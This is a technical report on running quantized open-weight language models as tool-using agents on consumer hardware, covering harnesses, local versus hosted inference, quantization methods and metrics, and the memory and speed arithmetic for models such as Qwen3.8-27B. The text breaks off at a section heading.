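# Quantized Small Models as Local Agents on Consumer Hardware

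## What a local agent is

A local agent is a language model that runs on its user's own machine and acts by using tools in a loop. A tool may read a file, edit code, run a command or query a weather service. The machine is usually consumer hardware, which in this report means a laptop, a desktop or a single graphics card with roughly 8 to 32 GB of graphics memory, or more where a laptop shares its memory with the graphics chip. In 2023 the models that fitted on such machines could do little more than produce text. By 2026 some of them could work through a programming task, and Microsoft was promoting them to professional developers. Because no AI company's server runs the model, the logging, automatic screening and account bans that companies apply to hosted models do not apply to it.

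### Tokens, weights and parameters

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, has a vocabulary of about 248,000 entries, according to its model card. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

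The parameters are the numbers inside that computation, and training sets their values. Most people also call them weights, though strictly the weights are only the parameters that multiply the signals passing through the network. "The weights" often means the file that holds them. The "27B" in a model's name stands for 27 billion parameters. Developers release most models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that takes two bytes per parameter. At that size, 27 billion parameters fill 54 GB, which is too much for the hardware described above. Quantization makes the file small enough to fit by storing the weights in fewer bits than they had in training, commonly about four bits per weight.

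Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use for each token. A dense model such as Qwen3.8-27B uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model splits a large part of its parameters into blocks called experts, and a small routing component selects a few experts for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each layer and uses four at a time, so only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters are active per token, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The number of active parameters largely determines the speed, but memory has to hold all the parameters because the next token may need different experts. Some model names include both numbers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active, so it needs more memory than a dense 27B model at the same precision but generates text faster.

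### The agent loop

On its own, a model only produces text. A second program, called the harness, turns it into an agent by giving it instructions and a list of tools, checking its output for tool requests, running the requested tools and returning the results to the model.

A small example, adapted from Ollama's *Tool calling*, the documentation of a popular program for running models locally, shows the steps. The harness offers two tools, one for the temperature in a city and one for the sky conditions there. Each comes with a name, a short description and the arguments it takes. A user asks which of New York and London is warmer, and what the weather is like in the warmer one. The model cannot know, and instead of an answer it generates a tool call, a piece of structured output in the JSON format:

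```json
{"name": "get_temperature", "arguments": {"city": "New York"}}
```

Nothing has happened yet at this point; the call is still only text. The harness parses it, finds the tool of that name, runs it with "New York" as the argument and adds the result, 22°C, to the conversation. Then it sends the whole conversation back to the model, which generates the same call for London. That one returns 15°C. With both readings in its input, the model can produce a call that it had no basis for at the start:

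```json
{"name": "get_conditions", "arguments": {"city": "New York"}}
```

The result is "Partly cloudy". On the next pass, the model outputs only a sentence for the user, with no tool call, so the loop ends. Ollama suggests telling the model in its instructions that it is in a loop and can make several tool calls, because it might otherwise stop after the first.

A coding agent works the same way with other tools. It lists the files, opens one, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error, and changes another line. A long task needs dozens to hundreds of calls that depend on one another, and each call makes the conversation longer. The model reads this input before it writes its first new token, in a phase called prefill. The KV cache stores intermediate results for every token read so far, so the runtime doesn't have to recompute them on each pass, but the cache takes up more memory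 as the conversation grows.

Most of the tokens an agent processes are input. *Using Local Coding Agents*, by the machine-learning author Raschka, reports logs from one run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. The run used about 578,000 input tokens and 4,500 output tokens over 25 turns, or about 23,000 in and 180 out per turn.

### Runtime and harness

The runtime is the program that loads the weights and generates the tokens. The most widely used runtime for local models is llama.cpp. Others include Ollama, MLX (for Apple's chips) and vLLM. Raschka compares the model to an engine and the harness to the operating environment in which the engine can do useful work. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Alibaba's Qwen Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI are harnesses.

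The runtime and harness communicate through a network address, even when both run on the same laptop. The runtime listens at a local address and accepts requests in a format that OpenAI introduced for its web service and much of the industry has since copied. A user can therefore pair almost any model with almost any harness by changing a line or two of configuration. The data scientist Boykis (2026) writes in *Running local models is good now* that a newcomer needs an inference engine (another term for the runtime), a harness and a model file. She uses the runtime LM Studio, the harness Pi and a model from Google's Gemma 4 family.

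The harness also gives the agent the ability to do damage. Boykis runs Pi inside a container, a sealed-off environment, so that a bad command cannot wipe her disk. Raschka had another AI agent audit Qwen Code's code, and it found that the harness could read files in its workspace by default but generally asked for the user's approval before writing to them. Users can switch such approvals off.

### Where the model runs

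An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An agent that uses one is local only if the model runs on the user's own machine. Open-weight models can also run on a company's servers. Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B in April 2026 as a free download and announced the same model as a paid service on its own servers. OpenAI likewise designed gpt-oss to run on a user's device or through outside hosting companies. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers much as the provider of a closed model can. It receives their prompts, can store and screen them, and can close their accounts.

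An agent can seem local because its harness runs on the user's computer, even when the model runs elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* explains how to use the model with OpenClaw, which it describes as a self-hosted, open-source agent. OpenClaw opens files and executes commands on the user's computer, but the configuration Alibaba supplies sends every prompt to an address on Alibaba's cloud, listed under Singapore. Those prompts include whatever the harness has put into the conversation, such as file contents, error messages and the results of earlier commands. An agent configured this way is not local, even though the model's weights are public.

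Whether an agent is local depends on who runs the model, because whoever runs it must receive its full input to compute the next token. A company that runs the model can see nearly all the information available to the agent, and it can refuse to keep running it.

An agent labeled "offline" is not necessarily local. In April 2026, GitHub added a setting to Copilot CLI that stops the program from contacting GitHub's servers and turns off telemetry, the usage data that software sends to its maker (GitHub, *Copilot CLI now supports BYOK and local models*, 2026). GitHub warns in its documentation that this isolates the user only if the model is also local or inside the same closed network. If the configured address belongs to a remote provider, prompts and code still go to that provider.

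With Ollama the difference can come down to a few characters. The company began to offer hosted models in September 2025, and as Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025) explains, they respond to the same commands as downloaded ones. In the list of models that Ollama's *Copilot CLI* suggests for GitHub's harness, "qwen3.5" stands beside "qwen3.5:cloud". The first runs on the user's machine and the second on Ollama's servers. Even a local network address proves little, because Ollama lets users reach its cloud models through the local interface as well. (It also lets them disable the cloud features altogether.)

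Two borderline cases count as local under the same rule. Raschka sometimes runs the harness on his Mac and the model on a second computer he owns, over an encrypted connection. This is still a local agent because no outside party runs the model. The other case is a local model under a harness that sends usage data to its maker. Raschka's audit found that Qwen Code, even with a model running under Ollama, could send session identifiers and data about tool use to Alibaba unless the user turned this off, while the prompts themselves might stay on the machine. The harness's maker learns that someone is using the agent, and something about how, but can't follow the work as a model host could.

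### From llama.cpp to Copilot

Local language models became practical in March 2023. Meta had released its LLaMA models to researchers under restrictive terms, and within days someone posted an unofficial download link. On 10 March the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, whose stated goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization. That night the programmer Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter version on his laptop from a file of about 4 GB, as he described in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023). He was enthusiastic, but he also listed spam, romance scams and disinformation among the likely uses. He wrote that companies such as OpenAI had previously had limited control over how people used these models, but that on private hardware "even those controls are gone".

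Ollama followed in July 2023 and simplified the process to one command to download a model by name and another to run it. In August the llama.cpp project introduced GGUF, the file format that most quantized models now use. For some time the models were the weak point. Boykis, who has used them since the early days, remembers them as slow, awkward and too inaccurate for most programming.

In Boykis's experience, gpt-oss-20b was the first exception. OpenAI released it with a larger model on 5 August 2025. They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and it had trained both to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. OpenAI supplied the weights already quantized so that the smaller model would run in 16 GB of memory. Boykis checked its answers against a hosted model much less often, though she calls this a personal impression without scientific evidence.

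Google released Gemma 4 in spring 2026 and designed it with agents in mind. Google's *Gemma 4* lists built-in support for tool calls and JSON output, and offers a mixture-of-experts version with 26 billion parameters for speed and a dense version with 31 billion for quality. By June, Boykis was using the 26-billion-parameter version for real programming work, such as splitting a notebook into modules and writing unit tests. She estimated its combined accuracy and speed at about 75% of what the best hosted models gave her, and thought that local models could not have done even these simple jobs six months earlier. This is one programmer's estimate, based on a well-equipped Mac with 64 GB of memory.

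Alibaba's Qwen models arrived over the same months. Their release notes date Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 16 April, Qwen3.6-27B to 22 April and Qwen3.8-27B to 14 August. Qwen describes Qwen3.8-27B as a model for completing tasks with many steps. *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026), published on Microsoft's developer blog on 5 November, presents it as the main model for Foundry Local, Microsoft's runtime. Users can connect it to GitHub Copilot and keep working without a network connection, and at four bits per weight the model fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot as a cloud service, so it was in effect offering customers a way to work without using its servers.

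### Why people run agents locally

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) studies how three Polish models call tools at different levels of compression. It gives four reasons to care about small local models even though hosted models are stronger and available to anyone with an internet connection.

The first reason to run an agent locally is confidentiality. Legal, medical and public-sector organisations are often not allowed to send documents to an outside service, so they need to know whether any model they can run themselves is good enough. Private users have a milder form of the same concern. Raschka, for example, would rather have a local model process his receipts than send them to OpenAI or Anthropic. However, running an agent locally hides not only a patient's file from an AI company but also everything else the agent does.

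The second reason is that an internet connection may be unavailable, either because an organisation has deliberately isolated its network or because the link is intermittent.

Cost is a weaker reason to run a model locally for some users than for others. Prejzner argues that at high volume the difference in price per call can decide whether a product exists. But Raschka, who likes local models and wrote a long tutorial on them, still does most of his daily work with Codex and Claude Code, partly because his subscription limits are so generous that he has not had to think about cost. Another advantage he mentions is that a downloaded model stays the same, whereas an upgrade to a hosted one can break a workflow that depended on the old version.

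Prejzner's last reason concerns national languages. Countries outside the English-speaking mainstream have built their own models, and he sees the ability to run them locally as a matter of technological sovereignty as well as money. Tool use places extra demands on these models because the user may write in Polish while the tool names and arguments are in English. Someone asking about the weather in Łódź will write "w Łodzi", in the locative case, and the model has to restore the dictionary form before the weather tool can find the city.

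## How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight with a small integer. For each short block of weights, the file also stores one or two numbers for converting the integers back into approximate weights. Rounding the weights loses information, and quantization methods differ mostly in how they distribute that loss.

### Rounding a block of weights

Suppose a block holds the eight weights in the first column below. Four bits can encode sixteen integers, for example −8 to 7. To map the weights onto them, the quantizer needs a step size, or scale. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses a common rule that divides the largest absolute value in the block by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits. Here the scale is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10. The quantizer divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest integer, and the runtime later multiplies that integer by the scale to approximate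 the original weight. Two bits can encode only four integers, −2 to 1, so the scale grows to 0.80 / 2 = 0.40.

| Weight | 4-bit integer | Restored | Error | 2-bit integer | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.80 | 0.00 | −2 | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
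| −0.27 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.03 | −1 | −0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.44 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| −0.09 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.58 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The average error is 0.021 at four bits and 0.086 at two, about four times as large. At two bits, the weights 0.31, 0.44 and 0.58 all become 0.40, and three of the smaller weights round to zero.

The weight with the largest magnitude sets the scale for the whole block. If the −0.80 were −8.0, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0 and six of the other seven weights would round to zero. Quantizers therefore keep blocks small, so that an outlier reduces the precision of fewer weights.

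Graphics cards have no instruction that multiplies a 4-bit integer by a 16-bit number, as Lin and colleagues explain, so the runtime converts each weight back to 16 bits just before using it. The model takes less memory and usually generates text faster because the card reads fewer bytes per token, although the amount of arithmetic does not fall.

### Bits per weight and file names

The eight integers above take 32 bits at four bits each, and a 16-bit scale brings the block to 48 bits, or 6 bits per weight. Sharing one scale across 32 weights lowers the average to 4.5 bits per weight. Larger blocks use less memory but round more coarsely.

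The k-quants, which the developer Iwan Kawrakow added to llama.cpp in 2023, save space by quantizing the scales as well. Modular's developer documentation page *block_Q4_K* lists the contents of one Q4_K block. The integers for 256 weights take 128 bytes. Another 12 bytes hold 6-bit scales and minimums for eight sub-blocks of 32 weights. The minimum shifts a sub-block's range so that it need not be centred on zero. The last 4 bytes hold two 16-bit numbers that apply to the whole block. The total is 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight.

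Actual files average more than that. llama.cpp's *quantize*, the documentation of the program that makes them, gives these measurements for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B:

| File type | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| F16 (16-bit) | 16.00 | 14.96 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 |

The digit in a name is the nominal number of bits, K marks a k-quant, and S, M or L stands for a small, medium or large mix. A mix uses mixed precision, giving more bits to some parts of the network than to others. The k-quants' original convention was to keep the output layer, which produces the token probabilities, at five bits, according to llama.cpp's change log *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*. Qwen's guide to the runtime, *llama.cpp*, notes that a suitable mix lowers the error considerably while increasing the size slightly.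 Q8_0 is an older, simpler type with one scale per block.

The gap between the bit count in a type's name and its actual size is widest at the low end. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the Q2_K type at 2.625 bits per weight, yet the Q2_K file of Llama-3.1-8B averages more than three. A newer family of types, whose names begin with IQ, goes lower, and IQ2_XXS averages 2.38 bits on the same model. A claim that a model works "at two bits" can therefore refer to quite different amounts of compression.

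Even the full name is not enough to identify what a file contains, because llama.cpp lets whoever makes the file choose a different quantization type for any part of the network. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compared 87 GGUF files of that model from seven uploaders.

### Better ways to round

Rounding to the nearest integer treats each weight separately. *GPTQ* (Frantar et al., 2022) instead rounds weights in a way that limits the change in the layer's output. If W is the layer's weight matrix, X a sample of its inputs and Ŵ the quantized matrix, GPTQ tries to minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖². It rounds W one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel as much of the new error as it can.

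If two weights from the block above, 0.58 and 0.12, always receive the same input, only their sum of 0.70 affects the output. At two bits, plain rounding turns them into 0.40 and 0, so the sum is 0.30 too low. GPTQ also rounds 0.58 to 0.40, but it adds the missing 0.18 to the second weight and rounds the resulting 0.30 to 0.40. The sum is then 0.80, which is only 0.10 too high, even though the second weight is further from its original value than with plain rounding.

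Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) is based on the observation that some weights matter far more than others. Weights are multiplied by activations, the signals that pass through the network, so large activations amplify a weight's rounding error. Lin and colleagues tested this on OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, at three bits. Plain rounding raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.9 to 23.5. Keeping 1% of the weight channels in 16 bits lowered it to 11.4 when they chose the channels with the largest activations, but only to 22.4 when they chose those with the largest weights.

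Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit numbers in one matrix is inefficient in hardware, so AWQ protects the important weights by scaling them. The 0.04 in the block above rounds to zero at four bits. If AWQ doubles it to 0.08 and halves the input it multiplies, the product stays the same, but 0.08 rounds to 0.10, or 0.05 in the original units, so the error drops from 0.04 to 0.01. The block's scale does not change, because −0.80 is still the largest weight in magnitude. Too large a factor would increase the scale and make the other weights less accurate, so AWQ searches for a factor that protects the important weights without adding too much error to the rest.

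*When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (Jiang, Chen and Tian, 2026) compares these methods on six models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison includes SignRound V2, which makes 200 rounds of small corrections to the rounding decisions and scales. The table gives average accuracy on ten short tests, on which the unquantized models averaged 64.3%.

| Bits | Plain rounding | GPTQ | AWQ | SignRound V2 |
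|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.7% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 63.3% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 57.6% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 30.8% | 53.6% |

The choice of quantization method hardly matters at four bits on tests like these. At two bits, GPTQ and AWQ did no better than plain rounding, and Jiang and colleagues count all three as collapsed.

Quantization-aware training goes further and changes the weights themselves, by training the model with rounding applied so that it learns weights that still work when rounded. Rounding is a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the slope can't show which way to adjust the weights. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, applies rounding when computing the model's output but ignores it when computing the corrections to the weights. *Right On Q* (2026) uses this approach at two and three bits, with 25,600 prompts that the quantized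 model answers itself. Quantization-aware training takes far more computation than a single pass of GPTQ, so model developers are better placed to use it than the people who repackage their models. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, whose expert weights were already in a 4-bit format during the later stages of training.

### Floating point, rotation and trellis codes

The methods so far mostly use evenly spaced levels. NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format from the chipmaker NVIDIA, spaces them unevenly. Each number has a sign and one of eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are. Every block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which again brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight, and the whole matrix shares one more scale. If the activations are also in NVFP4, NVIDIA's recent graphics cards can multiply the numbers directly, which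 makes the arithmetic itself faster.

Another approach deals with outliers by rotating the weight matrix. Rotating the pair (0.80, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.57, 0.57), which has no outlier. The runtime applies the matching rotation to the inputs, so the layer's output does not change. *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies a random rotation across the whole matrix. The rotated weights follow something close to a bell curve, whatever their original distribution, so one code can suit them all.

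QTIP uses a trellis code, in which the meaning of a stored bit depends on the bits before it. A small example from Tseng and colleagues has four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the values 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. The decoder slides a two-bit window along the stored string 0010110, one bit at a time. The windows are 00, 01, 10, 01, 11 and 10, so the weights are 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The six weights take seven bits to store, and each can have one of four values, compared with two in ordinary 1-bit rounding. Because neighbouring windows overlap, not every sequence is possible, and the quantizer must search for the allowed sequence closest to the original weights. QTIP's actual window is 16 bits wide, which gives 65,536 states, and at two bits per weight it moves two bits at a time.

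When weights follow a bell curve and are stored at two bits each, the best method of rounding each weight separately gives a mean squared error of 0.118. QTIP's code lowers this to 0.069. The theoretical minimum is 0.063, so better number formats can reduce the error only slightly further. *CurveTQ* (2026) reports that, at two bits, brief retraining after quantization helps more than switching between any two codes.

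Most of these methods were still in use in late 2026. Prejzner calls the k-quants the de facto format for running models locally. AWQ is common in vLLM, and *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it there for its 4-bit agents. NVIDIA publishes an NVFP4 version of Qwen3.8-27B, and the EXL3 format makes trellis codes available to local users. GPTQ is used mainly as a baseline and as a component of newer methods. *GSQ* (2026) applies learned rounding to the GGUF format and reports better results on Qwen3-4B than files from Unsloth, a popular uploader, at both Q3_K_M and Q2_K.

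### Calibration data

GPTQ and AWQ both require data on the inputs each layer typically receives. To collect it, the quantizer runs sample text, called calibration data, through the original model and records the activations. llama.cpp's equivalent is the importance matrix, an optional file that its documentation highly recommends.

Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 excerpts of 2,048 tokens from randomly chosen web pages. They considered this a strength because the calibration used no data from the tasks in their tests. However, the choice of text can affect the results. Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B to three bits, using either medical abstracts or company emails for calibration, and tested each version on both. Mismatched calibration text raised perplexity by 2.3 to 4.9 points with GPTQ and by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ, which overfits less because it uses only average magnitudes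 from the sample.

Unlike a web page, an agent's input consists of tool definitions in JSON, source files, error messages and the agent's own earlier calls, and it is much longer. The standard baselines in *QDA* (2026) use 2,048 texts that average fewer than 500 tokens each. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports a median context of 92,000 tokens in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Kim also objects that the usual methods weight every calibration token equally, although an agent's success depends on the tokens it writes itself.

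Some researchers have changed the calibration sample to better match the work agents do. *SAGE* (2026) includes tool-use prompts and has each model regenerate the answers, so that the text matches what that model would produce. *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents* (2026) calibrates on recorded agent runs from 57 customer-service tasks, and NariQ calibrates on coding sessions.

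How much the choice of calibration text matters depends on the number of bits. Jiang and colleagues took a generic sample and added training questions from the tests on which their 2-bit models had done worst. At four bits, this changed average accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point with every method. At two bits, average accuracy with SignRound V2 rose by 1.8 points, and nearly all of the gain was on the kinds of question they had added. In a further check on five of the models, about 90% of the gain remained when the calibration text marked wrong answers as correct, which suggests that the kind of text matters more than whether its content is correct. The tests used short questions, so they don't establish whether the same is true for agents, but they suggest that web text is a bigger problem below four bits than at four.

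### Perplexity and KL divergence

Running an agent through a benchmark takes hours or days. Most people who compare quantized files therefore use one of two quicker measures.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. For each token, the test takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) gives typical figures for a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. With plain rounding, its perplexity rose from 11.66 to 11.68 at eight bits, 13.23 at four and 31.14 at three. Perplexity tends to rise less in larger models. Kawrakow, posting as ikawrakow on GitHub, reported a 2.9% increase for Llama-3.1-8B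 in the Q4_K_S format.

KL divergence compares the quantized model with the original instead of with a text. If p(v) is the original's probability for token v, and q(v) the quantized model's, then at each position

KL = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Changes in perplexity can cancel out, because rounding makes some correct tokens likelier and others less likely. KL divergences cannot cancel, so the measure picks up smaller changes. The reported figure is normally an average over many positions. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* uses about 250,000 tokens, including samples of tool calls.

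In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, Kawrakow argues that perplexity is more sensitive to quantization errors than the usual benchmarks, and that KL divergence is closely related to perplexity. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) altered models by controlled amounts and found that all of them kept their accuracy as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01. That threshold is hard to reach with few bits. The 4-bit and 3-bit versions of the small Qwen model had divergences between 0.1 and 1.

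Perplexity identifies badly broken files, and *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) confirms this for GGUF files. The paper also describes two 2-bit models with nearly the same increase in perplexity, one of which had lost twelve times as many word definitions as the other. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial tasks, GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on every set of numerical questions.

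For an agent, the main problem with both measures is that they average over tokens. The Claude Code run that Raschka logged produced about 4,500 output tokens. A single wrong token is about 0.02% of them, but it might be part of a file name in a delete command.

KL divergence can also be higher for a change that doesn't affect the agent's tool call than for one that does. Suppose the model has to choose between the tools `get_temperature` and `get_conditions`, and the runtime always takes the more probable one. If quantization shifts the probabilities from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the KL divergence is 0.037 and the agent still calls the same tool. If it shifts them from 52% and 48% to 48% and 52%, the divergence is only 0.003, but the agent calls the other tool. Jang and colleagues suggest that such near-ties explain the tool errors of their 4-bit agents.

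The damage is also uneven across the text. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a 3-bit AWQ model with the unquantized original, token by token. The two differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where the reasoning can change direction. An average over all tokens understates these differences. Schwartz (2026), in *auto-bench*, found that KL divergence did not predict how well a small quantized model performed as a coding agent.

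A more direct test for agents is to compare the quantized model's decisions with the original's. *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents* looks for the first point in a run where the two models would take different kinds of action, call different tools or pass different arguments, ignoring differences in wording alone. This is slower than computing an average such as perplexity or KL divergence, but it detects a single wrong tool call. Those averages are still useful for discarding bad files, and the remaining files need to be tested on agent tasks.

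### The KV cache and smaller models

Users can quantize the KV cache separately from the weights, and doing so introduces its own errors. Jang and colleagues combined 4-bit weights with a 16-bit cache, so their results show the effect of quantizing the weights alone. Researchers often write this combination as W4A16, meaning 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

Using a smaller model reduces the number of parameters, which quantization leaves unchanged. Bielik-Minitron-7B, one of the Polish models that Prejzner tested, is a smaller version of another, the 11-billion-parameter Bielik-11B. Its developers removed parts of the larger network and trained the rest to imitate the original's output. Prejzner then quantized both models.

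Reducing the number of parameters and reducing the bits per weight can lead to the same file size. A model with 14 billion parameters at four bits per weight takes 7 GB, and so does one with 7 billion at eight. If a 4-bit 7B agent fails at a task, the rounding may have caused the failure, or the model may have been too small for the task even before quantization. The only way to find out is to run the same model at 16 bits.

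## What fits on a laptop or a single graphics card

Few people can run Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits at home, because the weights alone would fill two large graphics cards. A smaller version is usable if the machine's memory can hold both the weights and the KV cache, and if each turn is fast enough. A few lines of arithmetic predict both fairly well.

### Memory for the weights

The weights take up

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8

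*Qwen3.8 27B GSQ RCO GGUF*, a set of compressed files from the Austrian research group ISTA-DASLab, lists the language part of the model at 53.8 GB in BF16, or 26.9 billion parameters at two bytes each. At 3.00 bits per weight, the formula gives 26.9 × 3 / 8 = 10.1 GB, which matches the size of the group's 3-bit file. The full BF16 release is slightly larger, at 55.6 GB, mainly because it also contains a vision encoder and a small module that predicts several tokens ahead.

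At exactly four bits per parameter, the full release would shrink to 13.9 GB. According to Meswani, the 4-bit version that Microsoft runs in Foundry Local takes about 18 GB. A 4-bit version from the hosting company FriendliAI takes 18.31 GB. The model's published dimensions account for the extra size over 13.9 GB. Quantizers often leave two large matrices in 16 bits: the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer. Each has 5,120 numbers for each of the 248,320 vocabulary entries, or 1.27 billion parameters.

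| Part of the file | Size |
|---|---|
| 25.3 billion weights at 4 bits | 12.6 GB |
| Embedding table and output layer in BF16 | 5.1 GB |
| One 16-bit scale for every 128 weights | 0.4 GB |
| 27 smaller layers left in BF16 | 0.2 GB |
| Total | 18.3 GB |

GGUF files usually compress the two big matrices as well. *Qwen3.8 27B STQ* lists a Q4_K_M file of the language part at 16.55 GB, or 4.92 bits per weight.

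### Memory for the context

The KV cache gets its name from the keys and values that each attention layer stores for every token. The model compares a new token with the stored keys to find out which earlier tokens matter, and then mixes in their values. The cost per token is

bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and the KV heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer.

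Qwen reports that only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B use full attention, each with 4 KV heads of dimension 256. At 16-bit precision, the KV cache for these layers takes 2 (keys and values) × 16 layers × 4 heads × 256 dimensions × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes per token. A context of 64K (65,536) tokens takes 4.3 GB, and the model's full context of 262,144 tokens takes 17.2 GB.

The other 48 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of fixed size however long the text gets. If all 64 layers used full attention, the cache would be four times as large, and at 64K tokens it would take up nearly as much memory as the 4-bit weights. The summary still takes some memory, and mattbucci warns in *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ* that the runtime needs a separate copy for each request it handles at the same time.

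A graphics card sold as 24 GB holds about 25.8 billion bytes, because manufacturers count its memory in binary units. The 18.3 GB of weights and 4.3 GB of cache take up 22.6 GB, which leaves about 3 GB for intermediate results, the display and any helper model. Another 64K tokens would bring the total to 26.9 GB, too much for the card. Meswani gives the same limit of 64K tokens for a 24 GB card, and up to 262K for cards with 32 GB or more. Reaching 262K requires a compressed cache, which Foundry Local uses, because the weights and a 17.2 GB uncompressed cache would not fit on a 32 GB card. A compressed cache would also allow more than 64K tokens on the 24 GB card, so Microsoft's limit presumably leaves a safety margin.

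Hessling loaded a 19 GB file of Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same layer layout, with a 64K context and an 8-bit cache, and measured 22.1 GB in use on the card. The formulas give 21.3 GB, which suggests they leave out about 0.8 GB in this setup.

A laptop with shared memory has less room for a model than its specification suggests, because the operating system and open programs use the same memory. In *Nine coding harnesses vs. your laptop*, the programmer nasutton ran Qwen3.8-27B on a MacBook Pro with 24 GB of memory, the same nominal amount as the graphics card, and needed a 3-bit file and a 32K context to make it fit.

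### Reading speed and writing speed

To write one token, a dense model needs nearly all its weights, and the chip has to fetch them from memory. For the next token it fetches them all again. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Computing power limits the speed of prefill, when the model reads the prompt, because the chip already has all the input tokens and can apply each weight it fetches to hundreds of them. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 54 billion operations for a 27B model.

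In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, Bartlett (2026) measured both speeds on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB graphics card from 2020 that is still popular for local models. Running a 4-bit file of Qwen3.5-27B, the card read a 4,100-token prompt at 1,540 tokens per second and wrote at about 44, so reading was 35 times as fast. The table compares these figures with nasutton's rough ones for the MacBook, assuming a 3-bit file of about 12 GB and Apple's bandwidth figure for the basic M4 chip. The last row applies the speeds to an average turn from Raschka's Claude Code log, with 23,000 input tokens and 180 output tokens, as if the runtime had to read the entire input from scratch.

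| | MacBook Pro (M4, 24 GB) | RTX 3090 (24 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | about 12 GB | 17.1 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 120 GB/s | 936 GB/s |
| Ceiling on writing speed | 10 tokens/s | 55 tokens/s |
| Actual writing speed | about 10 tokens/s | 44 tokens/s |
| Actual reading speed | about 90 tokens/s | 1,540 tokens/s |
| One turn of the logged run | 256 s reading, 18 s writing | 15 s reading, 4 s writing |

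The graphics card generates text about four times as fast as the laptop and processes input (prefill) seventeen times as fast. A person chatting with a model mostly notices the generation speed. An agent processes far more text than it generates, so the laptop's slow prefill is the bigger handicap. Advertised speeds in tokens per second usually leave out prefill.

*Local LLM benchmarks on AMD Strix Halo* shows the two limits acting separately on another shared-memory chip. Switching graphics backends raised the reading speed of a dense 12B model from 716 to 928 tokens per second. Writing speed stayed at 14 to 15 tokens per second because it is limited by the speed of the memory, which a faster backend doesn't change.

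Text generation also slows down as the context grows, because the chip has to fetch the KV cache as well as the weights. At 64K tokens, the cache adds 4.3 GB, which would lower the RTX 3090's maximum speed from 55 to 44 tokens per second.

### Fewer bytes per token

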